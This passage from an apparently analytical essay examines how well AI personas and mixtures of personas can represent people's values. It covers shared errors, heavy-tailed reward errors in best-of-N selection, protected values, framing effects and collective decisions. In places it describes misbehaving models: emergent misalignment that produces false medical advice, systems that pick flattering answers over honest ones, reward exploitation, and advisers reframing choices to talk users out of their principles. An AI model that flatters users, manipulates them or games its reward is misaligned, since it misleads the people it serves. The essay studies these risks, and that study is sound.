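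*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that none of eight models matched the variety of real people, and that generating more personas from one model didn't fix this. Extra training on personas made the simulated population less varied. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found that giving two models demographic personas didn't clearly improve their overall predictions of Americans' answers to the World Values Survey.

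The source of the prompt seems to matter. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas worked better when they were based on enough evidence of people's behaviour and matched the target population, though it tested groups, not individuals. Descriptions based on people's past ratings have also worked well. Developers should therefore base personas on people's choices rather than on labels such as "religious" or "conservative".

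Different training could also help. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models harder to steer towards varied judgements. Spectrum Tuning, an alternative that uses more than 40 datasets with varied answers, made models better at following instructions and easier to steer.

### Commercial personality settings

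Companies already offer short lists of what look like personas. In November 2025, for example, ChatGPT users could choose among personalities such as Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Cynical. These names describe style more than values, so the choice does little to help a user who disagrees with the advice itself.

Users can also describe their values in their own instructions, but only within the company's limits. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to serve what people value within firm boundaries that it sets. In October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and minimising harm.

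Such boundaries can be a good idea, but they restrict the hull. If every setting gives at least a certain weight to preventing harm, every weighted average of the settings does too. A user who thinks adults should be free to take almost any risk would be outside the hull, however many personalities the company offered. Mitic and colleagues found many people whose top value was helpfulness or autonomy, so this gap could affect more than a few unusual users.

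## When does a close fit still leave people badly served?

Even if a developer filled the gaps in today's models, so that nearly everyone's measured values were close to a persona or a mix of personas, some users would still get bad advice. The personas might all make the same mistake, or a persona might fit a user well in general but badly on the options it recommends. Some values also can't be averaged, and some decisions affect many people at once.

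### Mistakes that every persona shares

Values that everyone shares don't count as dimensions, but a persona still has to get them right, and they may be complicated.

The forum debate about low-dimensional values in the first section centered on this point. One participant cited experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that has learned to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and praising Hitler. One or a few directions inside the model seem to control the change, so the model's idea of good and evil might be simple. But the elephant objection from the same debate applies here too, because such a direction doesn't contain what the model knows about good and evil. The debate produced only a loose upper limit on the size of that knowledge, about 8 gigabytes, which is the size of some of these models and includes everything else they know.

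Yudkowsky (2016), an early theorist of AI risk, argues in *Complexity of value* that the shared part is large. He claims that human values consist of many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them, and that leaving out a small part can ruin the result. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes could be the requirement that somebody is conscious to enjoy the happiness.

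How much value is lost when one part is missing depends on how the parts combine. Suppose good advice has to meet 20 equally important conditions. A persona that fails one of them still provides 95% of the value if the conditions add, but none if they multiply, as with a treatment plan that is right about everything except a fatal drug interaction. PCA models data as a sum of components, so a good statistical fit is little evidence about conditions that multiply.

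Adding more personas doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose everyone is at 0 on some axis and every persona is at 0.3. The weights sum to one, so every weighted average of the personas is also at 0.3, and everyone is at least 0.3 outside the hull. Adding a single persona at −0.1 would make 0 reachable, but everyone's mix would need 75% of its weight on that persona, which leaves little room to match their other values.

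Competition doesn't remove a shared mistake either. Suppose every AI provider overrates flattering answers by 0.3 and scores all other answers correctly. The definition of market alignment allows a constant shift, but the best one, subtracting 0.15 from every score, still leaves flattering answers 0.15 too high and the rest 0.15 too low. So ε is 0.15, and the user can lose up to 0.3. Losses close to 0.3 can happen because every provider would prefer a flattering answer that is almost 0.3 worse for the user than the honest one, and no rival has a reason to offer anything better.

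### When mistakes cancel out

Independent mistakes are much less of a problem. Collina and colleagues consider models that all aim at one user's utility function and miss at random, so that their errors average zero. They ask how many models it takes for a plain average to be within ε of the user's utility for every combination of an action and a situation:

**number of models > (ln(2 × combinations) − ln(chance of failure)) / 2ε²**

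For 1,000 combinations, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives (7.6 + 3.0) / 0.02, or about 530 models. The proof has two steps:

1. For any one combination, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray, puts the chance that the average of 530 models is off by more than 0.1 at about 1 in 20,000.
2. The chance that this happens for at least one of 1,000 combinations is at most 1,000 times as high, or 5%.

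A million combinations would need only 876 models, because the number of models grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations. Halving the tolerance has a larger effect, raising the number of models from 530 to about 2,120.

The bound assumes the average model is right, which is false when every persona is at 0.3. Adding more models then brings the average closer to the wrong answer. Today's models resemble one another in their values and their errors, so real markets probably fall between these two cases.

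The best reply to the problem of shared mistakes is that they are unusually easy to correct. A developer can fix a mistake that everyone dislikes without knowing anything about individual users, and one correction fixes it for everyone. Yudkowsky's argument also concerns an AI that has to be complete without learning anything more from people, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and continue to receive feedback. Image generators learned to draw faces without anyone writing down what a face is, and they rarely omit basic features such as the nose.

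But if every available answer is flattering, people's feedback can't show that they would prefer honesty, just as their choices between secular answers can't show their faith. The comparison with faces also has a limit. An image generator draws typical faces, but searching for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce something that looks nothing like a face. An adviser that looks for the best option among thousands works more like that search.

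### Picking the best of many options

Suppose a mix of personas scores options for a user, and its scores explain 80% of the variance in how much the user would value those options. This 80% measures variation across options for one person, so the mix may explain a different share of the variation between people.

If values and errors both follow a bell curve, the user loses only about a tenth of the possible gain, whether there are ten options or a million. With 1,000 options, the best one is on average 3.24 standard deviations better than a typical option, while the one with the highest score is 2.90 better. This is because choosing by score multiplies the average gain by the correlation between scores and values, which is √0.8, or 0.89. If the mix explained only 25% of the variance, roughly the share of stable political opinion that a left–right position explains, the user would lose half.

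The result is different if errors are rare but very large. Suppose the scores are exactly right except that each option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 15.8 extra points. The scores still explain 80% of the variance. But among 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the extra points, and an option with the extra points always wins, even if it is mediocre. The table shows the average gain in standard deviations.

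| Options | Perfect scores | Bell-shaped errors | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.37 |

With rare errors, the user does better with the best of ten options than with the best of 1,000.

Ordinary testing may miss such a problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model scores them 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but the reward model scores it 0.64. The reward explains 77% of the variance in quality across the answers the system normally produces, yet a system that maximises the reward always picks the third answer, which is the worst.

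### Why heavy tails can remove the whole gain

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, unlike height. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

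When an option's score is the sum of its value and an error, and both are bell-shaped, an extremely high score probably means that both are high. If one of them is heavy-tailed, the score more likely comes from an extreme result in that one alone. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to that of a random option as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and there is no limit on how good an option can be, the average value rises without limit.

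Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but this may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. If a model gives an answer with a reward of 10,000 once in every 1,000 conversations, its average reward rises by about 10, though it behaves almost exactly as before. With heavy tails, the original model already gives such answers often enough that the penalty for giving them slightly more often is tiny.

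How well a mix of personas serves someone depends on the kind of error in its scores. If the scores include something the user doesn't value, heavy tails in that error can remove the gain from optimising. If they only leave out something the user values that is unrelated to the rest, the user still gets the full benefit of everything the scores track. For example, someone with an unusual passion for sailing would miss the perfect harbour town but still get a good recommendation on climate and cost. But if the missing value competes with the others for money or time, hard optimisation takes those resources away from it.

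Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, one on random text and the other on both random text and a chatbot's writing. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one result was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text didn't find the kind of exploit they feared. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a large penalty. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed rewards don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

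Later work shows why it matters whether error is independent of value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases in which over-optimising is useless from cases in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. The result stays benign if value and error are both bell-shaped, but the paper also constructs a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and depends on value, and hard optimisation drives true value to zero.

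Even bell-shaped scores can cause trouble if bad answers vary more than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a rough number of answers at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one:

**e^((difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²))**

If right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3, the number is about 260. Choosing among a few answers improves accuracy, but choosing among thousands lowers it.

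Developers can limit the damage by capping the scores, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail, or by choosing among fewer options. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different penalty, which reacts more strongly when rare answers become more common, keeps the reward from inflating. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, a method that estimates the shape of the reward's tail and selects more cautiously when necessary. Several personas can also check one another, because an option that only one rates extremely highly is suspicious, but this works only if they don't share the same error. For everyday advice, where a user compares a few suggestions and can reject them, hard optimisation is probably a minor risk. It matters more for an agent that searches thousands of options and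 acts without asking.

### Values that refuse trade-offs

In a weighted average, enough of one good thing can make up for a loss of another. Many people reject such trade-offs for some of their values. Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) describes these values as absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. Someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any forest.

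Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with protected values seem to act as if those values had infinite utility. Averaging doesn't work with infinite values. Suppose persona A gives clearing an ancient forest an infinite penalty, while persona B gives it a penalty of 10. A mix with even 1% of its weight on A will never recommend clearing the forest, but giving A no weight ignores its objection. Replacing A's infinite penalty with a large finite one doesn't solve the problem, since a big enough benefit would then outweigh the penalty.

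Giving A some weight also brings in all of A's other refusals. If people hold ten protected values in every possible combination, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of refusals. Developers could cover all of them without 1,024 personas by letting users switch ten rules on or off, one for each refusal. The personas would then rank the remaining options.

Protected values may also be less absolute than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction. In 57% of their answers, the students said no benefit could justify the action. In a later experiment with 63 people, some had to look for counterexamples. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on the items they had reconsidered and barely changed on the others. People were also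 less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

When two protected values conflicted, most people could choose between them, and in 66% of cases they didn't think it would be immoral to sacrifice either one. The samples were small and mostly students, so the percentages are rough. Still, many refusals to trade off a value seem to be rules people haven't fully thought through.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded with moral outrage when someone put a price on a sacred value. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that they often go along with the same trade-off if someone presents it as routine or tragic. An AI adviser could use such reframing to help people reflect or to talk them out of their principles, and an observer may be unable to tell which it is doing. A sensible default would be to respect a refusal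 to make such a trade-off and mention exceptions only when they are relevant.

Other values may be impossible to rank. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise object that utility functions neglect this possibility. Suppose someone can't choose between a career in medicine and one in music. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would decide it, but often it doesn't, and no pair of numbers can represent that attitude. A persona could still help by explaining what each career offers, but a score that ranked one higher would imply a preference the person doesn't have.

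### When the question changes the answer

A close fit also depends on how researchers asked about someone's values. Bartels (2008) studied how people judge decisions that cause or allow harm to some people. When people saw one decision at a time, their approval depended on their moral rules and their style of thinking. When they saw both choices side by side, their ratings depended on the total harm, not on whether it was caused or allowed.

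The same person can have one value profile when answering single questions and another when a chatbot lays out the alternatives. A persona that matched the first profile might disagree with the person in the second situation. Adding a persona for each profile wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would still have to decide which profile represents the person's values.

In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, participants chose between actions in environmental scenarios that described the same outcomes in positive or negative terms. The wording strongly affected the choices of people with few protected values, but not of people with strong ones. It may therefore be easiest to get reliable measurements from people with strong protected values, even though their values are the hardest to average with other people's.

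Conversations can also create preferences. Baron and Leshner's participants changed some of their answers after a single request to think of counterexamples. If talking to a persona shifts a user's values towards the persona's, the fit will improve even when the persona is a poor choice. Suppose a user starts at 0.2 on one dimension and two personas are at 0 and 0.6. If people move halfway towards whichever persona they use, this user ends up at 0.1 with the first and 0.4 with the second. Persuasion has cut the second persona's error from 0.4 to 0.2, though the result looks like successful personalisation.

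Developers can reduce both problems by measuring values before a conversation as well as after it, and by asking important questions in more than one form. If the answers agree, the developer can use them with some confidence, and if they differ, the persona can show the user both and let them decide. This doesn't establish what the user valued all along, but people who form their views with a friend or a doctor can't be sure of that either.

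### Issues that cut across the old dimensions

Personas chosen to match existing disagreements can fail when a new one appears. For example, four personas might sit at the corners of an economic and cultural map. If a new issue splits the people in every corner evenly, any persona that takes a side disagrees with half of its users. If all four take the same side, no blend of the four matches anyone on the other side. Covering every combination of views would take eight personas, and a second such issue would raise the number to 16.

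AI policy may well be such an issue. Suppose a poll found that 60% of people on the left and 60% of people on the right wanted companies to slow down AI development. The left–right dimension would not help predict who holds this view, and a persona matched to users on that dimension would be wrong about 40% of them on either side. To test this properly, researchers would hide people's answers on AI and try to predict them from their views on older issues. Running the same test on polls from 2025 and 2026 could also show whether opinions on AI are becoming more partisan.

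Such issues don't always stay separate from the left-right divide. If parties take opposing sides on AI, opinions on it could align with that divide, as positions on civil rights and abortion did in the US Congress, and the old personas would fit again. But this may not happen, since newer cultural issues in several European countries have stayed largely separate. Developers should refit their personas as new issues arise.

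### Decisions that people share

Giving every user a perfectly matched persona wouldn't settle a decision that affects them all. Jonas, Kavya and Liam, the residents who disagreed about how to spend their city's surplus, would each get a different recommendation. A majority vote wouldn't help, because two of the three prefer parks to schools, two prefer schools to roads, and two prefer roads to parks, so each option would lose to another.

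Good individual advice can even leave everybody worse off. Suppose 100 farmers share a water supply. A new well gives its owner 3 units of benefit but does 5 units of damage, spread evenly over all the farmers, so its owner bears only 0.05 units. Each farmer's persona correctly advises digging. If all 100 dig, each gains 3 units and loses 5.

Protected values make shared decisions even harder. Baron and Leshner warn that one person who claims an infinite value could dominate any decision made by adding up values, and that two people with opposing absolute values could make a decision impossible. The guarantees about competing providers don't cover these conflicts either, because they apply to each user's action separately, while a reservoir or an election produces one outcome for everyone.

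Conflicts can also arise inside a single conversation. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) examines AI agents that work for organisations in regulated industries. If an agent discovers wrongdoing, the organisation may want it to follow confidentiality instructions, while a regulator may want it to report the wrongdoing. A persona that matched the organisation perfectly would be a poor match for the regulator.

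*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that alignment needs a way to manage trade-offs between different people's claims, and principles for deciding whose claims count. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly notes that a model shaped by shared values needs some way to combine or reconcile them. The number of dimensions doesn't determine these principles, but having more than one can make negotiation easier, because two groups that care most about different dimensions can each give way on the one that matters less to them.

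One reply is that personas don't have to resolve these conflicts, because elections, courts and contracts already do. People with excellent lawyers still disagree, but that is no reason to give them worse lawyers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, designed for mutual benefit and to limit harm, so that many different systems can serve different ends. Under such a standard, each farmer's persona could recommend a joint limit on wells instead of another well. But people disagree about the standards too. A libertarian and a socialist would set different limits on how much a persona may harm a neighbour to help its user. Giving them separate personas can't settle that disagreement, because the limits protect people only if they apply to everyone's personas.
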